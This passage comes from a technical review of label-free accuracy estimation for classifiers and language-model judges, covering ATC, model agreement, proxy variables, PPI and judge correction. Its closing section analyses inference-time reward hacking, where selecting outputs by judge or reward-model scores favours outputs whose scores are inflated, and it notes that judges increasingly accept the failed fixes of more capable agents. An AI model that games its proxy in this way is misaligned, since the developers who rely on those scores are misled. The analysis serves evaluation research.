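Any two scores that sort the cases in the same order give the same ATC estimate, as Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) show in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*. With two classes, nearly all the common scores produce the same order, including the highest probability and the entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread). With three or more classes, the orders can differ. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have the same maximum as 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but a different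 entropy. The choice of score made little difference in tests on tweets and banking queries, and Maaz and colleagues recommend the highest probability.

A single threshold can fail if the classifier is overconfident about one class and that class becomes more common. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore sets a separate threshold for each predicted class, so that the share of old cases above it matches the accuracy for that class.

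### Identical inputs, different accuracy

Two websites could receive the same 1,000 comments and use the same classifier to flag abuse, but define abuse differently. Moderators at one site apply the rule the classifier learned, while those at the other also count sarcasm as abuse. The classifier gives the same answers with the same confidence at both sites, so ATC estimates the same error rate for both, say 25%. The true rates could be 25% and 40%. Any other method that uses only the comments and the classifier's outputs would also give both sites the same estimate.

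Accuracy on the new data is identifiable only if assumptions about the shift determine how labels relate to inputs. Garg and colleagues also prove the converse. If that relation is known, the accuracy of any classifier can be computed from it and the new inputs. It follows that estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data, and that no single method works for every kind of shift.

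An analyst who can rule out a change in the labelling rule may still face two possibilities. Under covariate shift, the chance of each label for a given input stays the same. Under label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. Garg and colleagues use overlapping bell curves to show that the same new inputs can be consistent with both. For a simpler example, suppose a medical test has only two readings, high and low. Half the old patients are ill, and 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones have a high reading. The classifier calls everyone with a high reading ill. Among the new patients, 78% have high readings.

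| | Old data | New data, covariate shift | New data, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High readings | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Patients who are ill | 50% | 61% | 80% |
| Classifier's error rate | 20% | 22% | 14% |

The readings fit equally well whether the classifier has become slightly worse or clearly better. To tell which happened, the analyst has to know something about why high readings have become more common.

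### Errors in the original tests

In 2022, Garg and colleagues measured the average gap between estimated and true accuracy for image classifiers and a small language model. On naturally collected variants of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the gap was 0.8 percentage points for one version of ATC and 6.0 for average confidence. On Amazon reviews, the gap was 1.6 points for ATC and 2.4 for average confidence, and on a set of online comments it was 7.1 and 11.0.

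The largest errors came from new subpopulations, where the categories stay the same but contain different kinds of things. For example, a dog classifier might have to recognise breeds that were missing from its training data. On the hardest of these datasets, ATC was off by 18 to 20 points and average confidence by about 30.

ATC is provably correct in one simple model. The classifier in this model uses two features, one that always indicates the correct answer and one that only tends to occur with it, as grassy backgrounds do with cows. All the errors and all the cases below the threshold are ones where the second feature misleads. If misleading cases become twice as common, both groups double in size and the estimate stays correct. The proof requires the reliable feature to keep the same range of values. If that range shrinks in the new data, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

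Real data don't follow this model closely. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting performance after a shift. The methods failed on datasets where an attribute had a strong but spurious correlation with the category, but did much better on subpopulations without such a correlation. On seven categories of images in different styles, the rank correlation between ATC's estimates and true performance ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. Rank correlation only measures whether the estimates are in the right order, so it would be the same if they were all 20 points too high.

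### Confidence in language models

A language model that writes free text has no single confidence score for its answer, so researchers often ask it to state one. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) did this with 15 leading models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models were reasonably accurate but scored worse on calibration than someone who guesses at random and reports appropriately low confidence.

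ATC can work even when confidence is poorly calibrated, because it uses confidence only to sort cases. Its estimate is correct only if the number of right answers below the threshold equals the number of errors above it on the new data. Both numbers tend to be smaller when right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the AUROC, the probability that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one. The AUROC was 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for another. These figures are high, but they come from 100 trivia questions on which the models made only nine and eight errors.

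Rewording the request for a confidence score, with the answer held fixed, moved the scores of 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. If all those scores moved in the same direction, ATC's estimate would change by 4 to 9 percentage points even though the questions and answers stayed the same. An analyst should at least use exactly the same prompt on the old and new data.

Another proxy is how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses this agreement to learn confidence estimates without labels. On mathematics, the method was as well calibrated as one trained on labels. But its unlabelled training questions came from the same distribution as the test questions, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when the distribution shifts. In the trivia test by Meyer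 and colleagues, three further samples all repeated the wrong answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) tests an internal proxy, the spread of a model's representations, on datasets unlike those in its main experiments. The researchers used labels to build groups of questions with a known share of correct answers. On one dataset, the spread for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was 0.089 when every answer was right and 0.076 when 30% were. For the version with 1 billion parameters, it was 0.194 and 0.190, a difference of about one and a half standard errors. The spread may help find questions that are hard for the larger model, but it indicates little about the smaller model's accuracy.

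### Agreement between models

An analyst can also train the same network twice with different random seeds and count how often the two copies disagree on the new data. The disagreement rate equals the error rate if certain calibration conditions hold on that data, but checking those conditions requires labels.

Shared mistakes make this estimate too low. Suppose two copies are each wrong on 20% of cases and give the same wrong answer on 15%. Each is then wrong alone on 5%, so they disagree on 10%, and the estimated error rate is 10%, half the true rate.

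*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 18 groups of shifted image data. The table gives average errors in percentage points for two groups that Garg and colleagues also tested, followed by the 2026 paper's average.

| Method | MNIST, 2022 | MNIST, 2026 | ImageNet-200, 2022 | ImageNet-200, 2026 | All 18 groups, 2026 |
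|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 14.8 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| Disagreement of two copies | 24.4 | 25.1 | 5.1 | 31.3 | 14.9 |
| ATC, highest probability | 2.4 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 8.5 |

ATC still has the lowest average error of the three methods, but on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it did much better than the average-confidence method in the earlier tests and much worse in the 2026 tests. The two teams used different networks for the digits, and the 2026 tests included networks saved at several stages of training. Whatever the cause, a method's small error on one network is weak evidence that its error will be small on another, even on the same kind of data.

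The best method in the 2026 comparison combines the classifier's probabilities with those of CLIP, a model trained on a very broad collection of images and captions, and measures how well the classifier's answers match the combination. It then sets a threshold as ATC does. Its average error was 6.5 points. With random numbers in place of CLIP's output, the error was 8.1, about the same as ATC's, so the information from CLIP seems to account for most of the improvement. Li and colleagues leave the extension to language for future work.

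Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so their disagreement rate can underestimate their error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models on questions that both got wrong, and more of it between more accurate models. The most extreme example is a pair of models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. They agreed even more often overall, so using their disagreement rate to estimate error would give under 0.2% for each.

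Shared errors also limit majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but which one can't be identified from the votes alone.

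Agreement can still help rank models. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) compares a language model's labels for data with those from a separate student model, and reports a strong positive correlation between their consistency and the accuracy of the labels. An analyst would need labelled cases to turn consistency into an accuracy figure. The figure could go out of date, because the same disagreement rate implies more errors if newer models share more of their mistakes.

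### When accuracies lie on a line

Across many image datasets, when models' accuracy on new data is plotted against their accuracy on old data, the points fall close to a rising straight line. Anyone who knows the line can use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that the fit is usually checked with R². However, fitting the line requires labels for the new data.

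*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when neural networks' accuracies on new data, plotted against their accuracies on the original data, lie on a line, the agreement rates between pairs of networks tend to lie on a line with the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an analyst can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the original data.

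For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of old cases and 80% of new ones, and another pair on 80% and 65%. The line through these points is

new = 1.5 × old − 55

A network with 86% accuracy on the old data should then have 1.5 × 86 − 55 = 74% accuracy on the new data. The actual method uses many pairs and first applies a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Unlike the disagreement rate, this estimate can be right even if the networks share many mistakes, as long as the two lines coincide.

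The accuracy line does not always exist. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) names two exceptions, the datasets Camelyon-WILDS (medical images) and SearchQA (question answering). *Agreement-on-the-Line* suggests a warning sign that needs no labels: if the agreement rates are scattered, the accuracies probably are too. This pattern has been observed but can't be guaranteed, because the two websites with identical comments would produce identical agreement lines, and at most one of those lines could give the right accuracies.

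### Shift in a hidden cause

Sometimes an unobserved variable affects both the inputs and the labels. For instance, patients' backgrounds influence both how their X-rays look and how likely they are to be ill, and these backgrounds may differ between hospitals. If the mix of backgrounds changes, neither covariate shift nor label shift describes what happens. In *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024) handle this case by adding a proxy for the unobserved variable.

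Suppose heavy smoking is the hidden cause. No hospital records it, but doctors do record stained fingers, which are more common among smokers. The table covers only patients whose X-rays look alike, at two hospitals where diagnoses are known and a third where they aren't.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained fingers | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Ill | 40% | 60% | unknown |

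Tsai and colleagues look for a "bridge function", which here consists of two numbers, m₁ for patients with stained fingers and m₀ for the rest. Their weighted average must give the share of ill patients at every hospital:

0.3 m₁ + 0.7 m₀ = 0.4

0.7 m₁ + 0.3 m₀ = 0.6

The solution is m₁ = 0.75 and m₀ = 0.25. The share of ill patients at hospital C is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65%. A classifier that calls all these patients ill is right 65% of the time at hospital C, compared with 40% at hospital A. Repeating the calculation for other kinds of X-ray gives the classifier's overall accuracy and shows which of its answers to change, without the analyst needing to know how many patients smoke.

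The calculation works only under certain conditions:

- **Independence.** Once smoking is known, stained fingers must have no further connection with the X-ray or the hospital. If doctors at hospital C check fingers more carefully, the higher rate of stains will look like a higher rate of smoking. The relation between smoking, X-rays and illness must also be the same at every hospital.
- **Richness.** The proxy must have at least as many values as the hidden cause, and there must be at least as many labelled hospitals. They must also differ enough in their patients, because two hospitals with the same share of smokers would give the same equation twice.
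- **Overlap.** Every value of the hidden cause that occurs at the new hospital must also occur at the old ones.

If the hidden cause is continuous, no finite number of hospitals is enough in general, but if the relations are smooth, the error should shrink as the number of hospitals grows. Tsai and colleagues also have a version that needs only one labelled hospital. In this version, the analyst must observe another variable at both hospitals, one through which the input affects the label, such as the clinical features visible in a knee X-ray.

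In one simulation with three labelled domains, the method reached an AUROC of 0.885. A model trained on the pooled data got 0.803, and one trained on labelled data from the new domain got 0.943. In another simulation, the method improved on pooled training by less than 0.01.

A small test on real chest X-rays gave mixed results. Tsai and colleagues resampled the images so that the link between a patient's sex and the diagnosis changed between domains, and they used age as the proxy. The version of the method that used an additional variable, taken from the radiologists' reports, recovered much of the lost performance. The version that used multiple domains didn't succeed. It had two domains, and the parameter that set the link was 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other. The researchers suggest that the domains may have been too few or too similar for the amount of noise.

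In the smoking example, 25% of these patients smoke at hospital A and 75% at hospital B. If hospital B's measured illness rate is 2 points too high, the estimate for hospital C rises from 65% to 67.5%. If instead 10% smoke at hospital A and 20% at hospital B, the same error raises the estimate to about 80%. When the hospitals are this similar, their equations are nearly identical, so a small error in the data causes a large error in the answer, as with collinear proxies.

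### Imperfect proxies for the hidden cause

Often the proxy cannot distinguish all the values of the hidden cause. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*. In one of their examples, an expert rates drone manufacturers but can't tell some levels of quality apart. The paper groups values that the proxy can't distinguish into classes, and proves that the observed domains can still determine a unique prediction for a new domain if there are at least as many observed domains as classes and the proportions of the classes differ enough between those domains.

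A unique prediction can still be wrong. Suppose cigarette and pipe smokers have equally stained fingers, but cigarette smokers are ill more often. If hospital C has the expected number of smokers but more of them smoke cigarettes, its illness rate will be higher than the one predicted from stains. The prediction is reliable only if the mix within each class stays the same or does not affect the outcome.

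Their method also chooses which cases to request proxy readings for, since an expert's time is expensive, and it adjusts the bridge function with a few labelled cases from the new domain. In a simulation with a strong shift, its mean squared error was 0.40, compared with 1.09 for the method of Tsai and colleagues and 0.73 for a model trained on a few labels alone. On data about premature infants, the corresponding errors were 0.067, 0.110 and 0.086. The infants' clinical measurements were real, but the researchers generated the hidden cause, the proxy and the outcome. The new method also had an advantage over the older one, which uses no labels from the new domain.

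Some hidden causes leave no usable proxy. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers shifts in variables that a language model can't capture from the text it receives, and proposes a bound on performance instead of a single estimate. How tight the bound is depends on how strongly the omitted variables matter. Researchers can use the bound in reverse to infer that strength, but only if they have labels from the new data.

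## Correcting the scores given by a judge model

Open questions put to a chatbot usually have no answer key. People can decide which answers are acceptable, but this is slow and expensive, so developers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers in place of a human. The target is the share of answers that a human would accept, and the proxy is the share that the judge accepts. A judge can grade far more answers than people can, which removes most of the sampling error but none of the error from the judge's mistakes.

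### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of good answers (those a human would accept) that the judge also accepts. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. If θ is the true share of good answers, the share that the judge accepts is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.9, the specificity is 0.8, and 60% of a system's answers are good. The judge then accepts 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 of all answers correctly and 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 by mistake, so it reports 0.62. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction

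θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is 0.42/0.70, or 0.60. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests.

The raw score is off by only 2 points here because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. They cancel exactly when two thirds of the answers are good. A better system with 80% good answers would score 76%, so a real difference of 20 points between the systems would look like 14. The judge multiplies such differences by 0.7, the denominator of the correction, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

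The correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated false-positive rate when the thing being counted is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a platform where one item in a thousand breaks the rules. A model that catches 90% of these items and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag almost twice as many items as break the rules. Correcting this requires a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate, which takes many labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates its judge's false-positive rate from 94 pairs of review comments, of which the judge misclassified three, and applies the correction to 65,704 pairs. The estimate is 3.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 9%. The paper's intervals include this uncertainty.

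The formula can also fail to give a useful estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which the judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. When p is zero, the corrected defect rate is zero or negative, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not estimate the two error rates separately. It measures the judge's average error on a small sample with human labels and subtracts it:

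estimate = judge's share on unlabelled answers − (judge's share − human share) on labelled answers

Suppose the judge accepts 62% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On another 200 answers, the judge accepts 64% and human reviewers accept 61%. The estimate is 62 − 3, or 59%. With n unlabelled and m labelled answers, and every verdict scored 1 or 0, the variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p)/n + var(judge − human)/m

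Using the human labels alone gives a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m. When n is large, PPI is more precise than this if the judge's error has a lower variance than the human verdicts. Equivalently, the rate at which humans accept answers must be more than 50 percentage points higher for answers the judge approves than for answers it rejects. The judge in the example easily meets this condition, with rates of 87% and 16%. A weaker judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.5 would also approve 62% of this system's answers, but the two rates would be 68% and 47%, so PPI would be less precise than the human labels alone.

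A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human share on labelled answers + λ × (judge's share on unlabelled answers − judge's share on labelled answers)

This weighted estimator has the same form as AIPW, the benchmark method that corrects for an unusually easy or hard sample of questions. With a weight of 1 it is ordinary PPI, and with a weight of 0 it uses only the human labels. With the best weight and unlimited judged answers, its variance is θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²)/m, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones.

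The table gives standard errors in percentage points for the two judges, with 200 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled answers.

| Method | Judge with 0.9 and 0.8 | Judge with 0.7 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 3.5 | 17.0 |
| PPI | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 2.5 | 3.4 |

A judge that is right 86% of the time thus saves no labels under the older correction, because the correction uses the labels only to estimate error rates. It discards the direct estimate, which is the share of good answers among the 200 labelled ones. The correction does better than the human labels alone only if ρ² is above one half, and for the better judge ρ² is 0.499. PPI++ in effect combines the direct estimate with the corrected one.

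### What the comparisons found

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI never has a larger variance than the older sensitivity and specificity correction, and the two variances are equal only for a perfect judge. They also simulated sets of 2,000 answers with human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of them. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the older correction gave confidence intervals about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI.

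Another experiment used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. The goal was to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. Two OpenAI models were the judges, and a random 10% of the votes served as the labelled sample. For some pairs, 90% intervals from the raw judge scores never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. Intervals from the older correction always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. PPI++ intervals contained it close to the intended 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide.

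In this test, PPI++ was clearly better than the older correction, but not clearly better than using no judge. A plain average of 41 to 49 votes has a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so using them does not seem to have reduced the number of labels needed.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) measured how many labels a judge saves. Eight models graded one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key stood in for human reviewers. For each of the 56 pairs, the paper compared the number of labels needed without a judge with the number needed to calibrate the older correction to the same precision. The judge saved labels for only 6 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, it saved labels for none.

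High agreement did not guarantee a good ratio. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but the ratio was only 0.25. GPT-5.5 gets about 80.5% of the questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right nearly as often. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, had a ratio of 1.45. PPI++ would raise these ratios to at most 1.25 and 2.45, because with unlimited judged answers and randomly chosen labels its ratio is 1 higher than that of the older correction.

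The same number of labels can also give a more accurate estimate without a judge model. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Like average thresholded confidence, this method does not require well-calibrated confidence scores.

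Savings from PPI vary across real tasks. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated the share of relevant products among the top four results of a shopping search. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 searches to 30 human-labelled ones cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as labelling 18 more searches would have. The judgments cost $946, but 3,000 judged searches gave nearly the same precision, so about $47 should have been enough. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found no gain from using judges to estimate workers' average ratings. The median ratio of the standard deviation with the judge to that without it was 1.00, and the intervals were wider with the judge at every number of labels tested.

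### When the error rates are known only within bounds

Most of the remaining uncertainty in these estimates comes from not knowing the judge's exact error rates. If an analyst knew them, the standard error for the better judge in the table would fall from 2.5 points to about 0.7. Even without the exact rates, an analyst may be able to rule out some values for them.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a system's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. They choose the values that make the observed human and judge verdicts most likely, while keeping the error rates within set intervals. Intervals that are too wide hardly reduce the variance, while narrow intervals that exclude the true rates introduce a bias that more data will not remove. In the running example, fixing the specificity at 0.80 when it is really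 0.75 would add about 3 points to the estimate. When failures are rare, the rate at which the judge wrongly flags good answers matters most. At a failure rate of 5%, an error in that rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the share of failures the judge catches.

The researchers tested the method on the mistakes of a small model that classifies toxic comments, and on the share of unsafe replies from a chatbot. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and sets separate bounds for each group lowered it by up to 23% on the comments and by more than 30% on the replies. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. A 30% cut in squared error reduces the typical error by about 16%, which is useful but not dramatic. The bounds also come from the same human labels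 as the estimate, which the paper's theory doesn't cover. Bounds from earlier experience with the judge would add more information, but they would be wrong if its error rates had changed.

### When the human labels are uncertain

Human reviewers often disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five reviewers gave the same label to only about 25% of the replies. A judge's yes-or-no verdicts matched the most common label about 80% of the time when three or four reviewers agreed, and 75.5% when only two did. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert labelled 320 replies to users who disputed a claim, and a second expert independently labelled 100 of them. On the main question, what became of the claim, the judge agreed with the first expert about as well as the second expert did. Agreement beyond chance was 0.52 for the judge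 and 0.54 for the second expert, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

If the target is the share of answers that a randomly chosen reviewer would accept, disagreement among reviewers adds noise but no bias, and the variance θ(1 − θ)/m already includes that noise. But the disagreement limits how strongly any judge's scores can correlate with single labels, and therefore how many labels the judge can save.

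Reviewers' systematic mistakes matter if the goal is to measure correctness. Suppose 60% of answers are correct, and reviewers accept all of those plus a fifth of the wrong ones because they sound convincing. The reviewers then accept 68%, and both corrections will estimate that figure instead of 60%. An analyst who knew the reviewers' own error rates could apply the Rogan–Gladen formula a second time, (0.68 + 0.8 − 1)/(1 + 0.8 − 1), and recover 60%. But measuring those error rates requires a more accurate standard than the reviewers' judgments.

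If the judge is convinced by the same wrong answers as the reviewers, it will agree with them every time, and PPI will have nothing to correct. *JABER* (2026) therefore proposes a statistical model of human and AI labels that treats agreement as evidence of either a correct label or a shared bias, and updates the probability of each as more judgments arrive.

### Reusing an old calibration sample

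Suppose the developers release a new version of the system. Its true share of good answers is still 60%, but its bad answers are more polished, and the judge's specificity on them falls to 0.6. This is a concept shift, because a verdict of "acceptable" is now weaker evidence of a good answer. The judge's raw score is 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.40, or 70%. Correcting it with the old rates gives 0.50/0.70, or 71%, which is further from the true 60% than the raw score. PPI with the old labels subtracts the old average error of 2 points and gives 68%.

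| New system | True share | Judge's score | Correction with old error rates | PPI with old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity falls to 0.6 | 60% | 70% | 71% | 68% |
| More good answers, same error rates | 80% | 76% | 80% | 74% |

The second row is the best argument for reusing the older correction. If the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is good, the judge's error rates stay the same when the share of good answers changes, as under label shift. PPI needs new labels even then, because the judge's average error depends on that share. An analyst evaluating many systems with one labelled sample may therefore prefer the older correction despite its larger variance.

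*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested whether a judge's error rates carry over between two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on two MMLU-Pro subjects. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead in accuracy, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 0.3 | 4.8 |
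| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Older correction, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Older correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and the shared correction made Gemma look far worse than Qwen when it was slightly better. Even PPI++ missed the true difference. PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions when the judge is this uninformative, so one possible cause is that those questions happened to favour Gemma. The maths result is more worrying for anyone who wants to reuse a calibration sample. The difference in J there was small enough to be chance, so a check would not have detected a problem, but the shared correction still gave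 a wrong answer that appeared certain.

Calibrating a judge on an older version of a system can make it worse at comparing that version with a newer one. Jiapeng Li (2026) tested this in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* with AI agents that fix faults in real software, where running the software's tests shows whether a fix works. The study compared 20 pairs of versions on 250 faults, with three judges. Calibrating each judge on the older version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. Some of the increase is probably noise, since the correction also magnifies sampling error in the rates measured on the older version.

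The systematic part follows a simple formula. If the older version's true share is known, the error from reusing its rates is

(change in sensitivity × θ + change in false-positive rate × (1 − θ)) / old J

where θ is the new version's true share. In the running example this is 0.2 × 0.40/0.7, or 11.4 points. Jiapeng Li also found that judges accepted more of the failed fixes from more capable agents. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent, the average rank correlation between capability and false acceptance was 0.94. An old calibration sample would then tend to flatter each new version. Scoring the old labelled answers again will reveal a change in the judge, but cannot reveal this problem, because those answers have not changed.

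*SCOPE* (2026) sets a threshold for when a judge should abstain, to keep errors to at most 10% of its remaining verdicts. Thresholds carried over between two benchmarks of similar difficulty. With a threshold set on an easier benchmark, however, up to 20% of the remaining verdicts on a harder one were wrong.

An analyst could justify reusing the old correction by labelling some of the new system's answers and checking that the error rates have not changed, but an adequate check needs many labels. If specificity fell from 0.80 to 0.75, the old correction would be off by about 3 points. Detecting that fall with 80% power takes about 530 bad answers, or about 1,300 labelled answers if 40% are bad. The analyst could estimate the true share from those labels alone, with a standard error of 1.4 points, and would hardly need the old sample. Reuse is easier to justify for repeated evaluations of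 an unchanged system on similar questions, because one check can cover many evaluations.

Even with new labels, a judge may not greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In Jiapeng Li's comparisons of two versions on the same 80 labelled tasks, adding a judge narrowed the intervals by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would. Two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has few differences to detect.

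### Allowing for a proxy's past bias

Sometimes no labels from the new system are available when a decision is due. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, propose using the proxy's record on earlier systems or populations to widen its interval. The method needs only the past estimates and their standard errors:

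1. For each earlier case, subtract the human estimate from the proxy estimate.
2. Average these differences to get the typical bias.
3. Compute the variance of the differences and subtract the part that sampling error would produce. The remainder, γ², measures how much the bias itself varies. If it comes out negative, set it to zero.

The 95% interval for the new case is then

proxy estimate − typical bias ± 1.96 × √(sampling variance + γ²)

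Suppose a judge's scores for five earlier systems were 2, 6, 4, 9 and −1 points above the human scores. The typical bias is 4 points and the variance of the differences is 11.6. If sampling error accounts for 4 of that variance, γ² is 7.6. For a new system with a judge score of 70% and a standard error of 1 point, the interval runs from 60.3% to 71.7%, compared with about 68% to 72% without the adjustment. If the true share is 60%, as in the running example, the wider interval still narrowly excludes it, because the judge's bias is then 10 points, larger than for any of the five earlier systems. Because there are so few earlier systems, the researchers recommend resampling them to allow for uncertainty in the typical bias and in γ², which usually widens the interval further.

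The method was tested on comments from 25 news sites, with a trained text classifier as the proxy for human labels of toxicity. Each site in turn was treated as new, to see whether the proxy's 95% interval overlapped the interval from the human labels. The adjustment raised the share that overlapped from 64% to 96%. This is a lenient test, since two intervals can overlap even if one of them misses the true value. The adjustment also widened the proxy's intervals, from an average of 0.5 times the width of those from the human labels to 1.3 times.

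The method can also be added to PPI when the labels come from other populations. In simulations where the relation between proxy and target varied, unadjusted PPI intervals contained the true value less often as the samples grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. The adjusted intervals stopped narrowing once bias accounted for most of the uncertainty.

The adjustment assumes that the next bias is drawn at random from the same distribution as the earlier ones. If judges accept more bad answers as systems become more capable, the bias grows, and the average of past biases will be too low for the newest system. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues describe an extension that lets the typical bias change over time, but they acknowledge that no adjustment can correct for a change unlike any in the past data. Training a system to score well with its judge, or with a reward model that predicts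 human preferences, could cause such a change.

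## What happens when a system is optimised against its proxy

A judge or reward model that is accurate on ordinary answers may still be unreliable for choosing the best ones. Selecting outputs by score itself creates a distribution shift, because an output can score highly when it is good or when its score is much too high for its quality. The more candidates a developer searches, the larger the errors in the selected outputs' scores tend to be.

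### The best of a thousand

Suppose again that a proxy is the sum of a target and an independent error, both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy then has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest proxy score among 1,000 candidates is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 4.6. The proxy's reliability is 0.5, so the top-scoring candidate's expected target value is half its score, about 2.3. The other 2.3 is error, although error averages zero in the whole pool. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

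Selection still helps. The winner's target value of 2.3 is well above the pool's average of 0, though below the 3.24 that the developer would get by selecting on the target itself. The best of a million candidates would score about 6.9 on the proxy and 3.4 on the target. The regression slope of 0.5 remains correct after selection, because selection has only made high proxy values more common, which is a covariate shift. Applying the slope to the winner's proxy score therefore gives an estimate that is right on average, whereas using the raw score overestimates the target by 2.3.

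Selecting cases by their proxy scores makes the proxy worse at ranking the selected cases. Suppose the correlation between proxy and target is 0.71 in a pool of candidates. If many developers each pick the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, the correlation among their picks is about 0.33, because the picks' proxy scores are all close together.

### Heavy-tailed error

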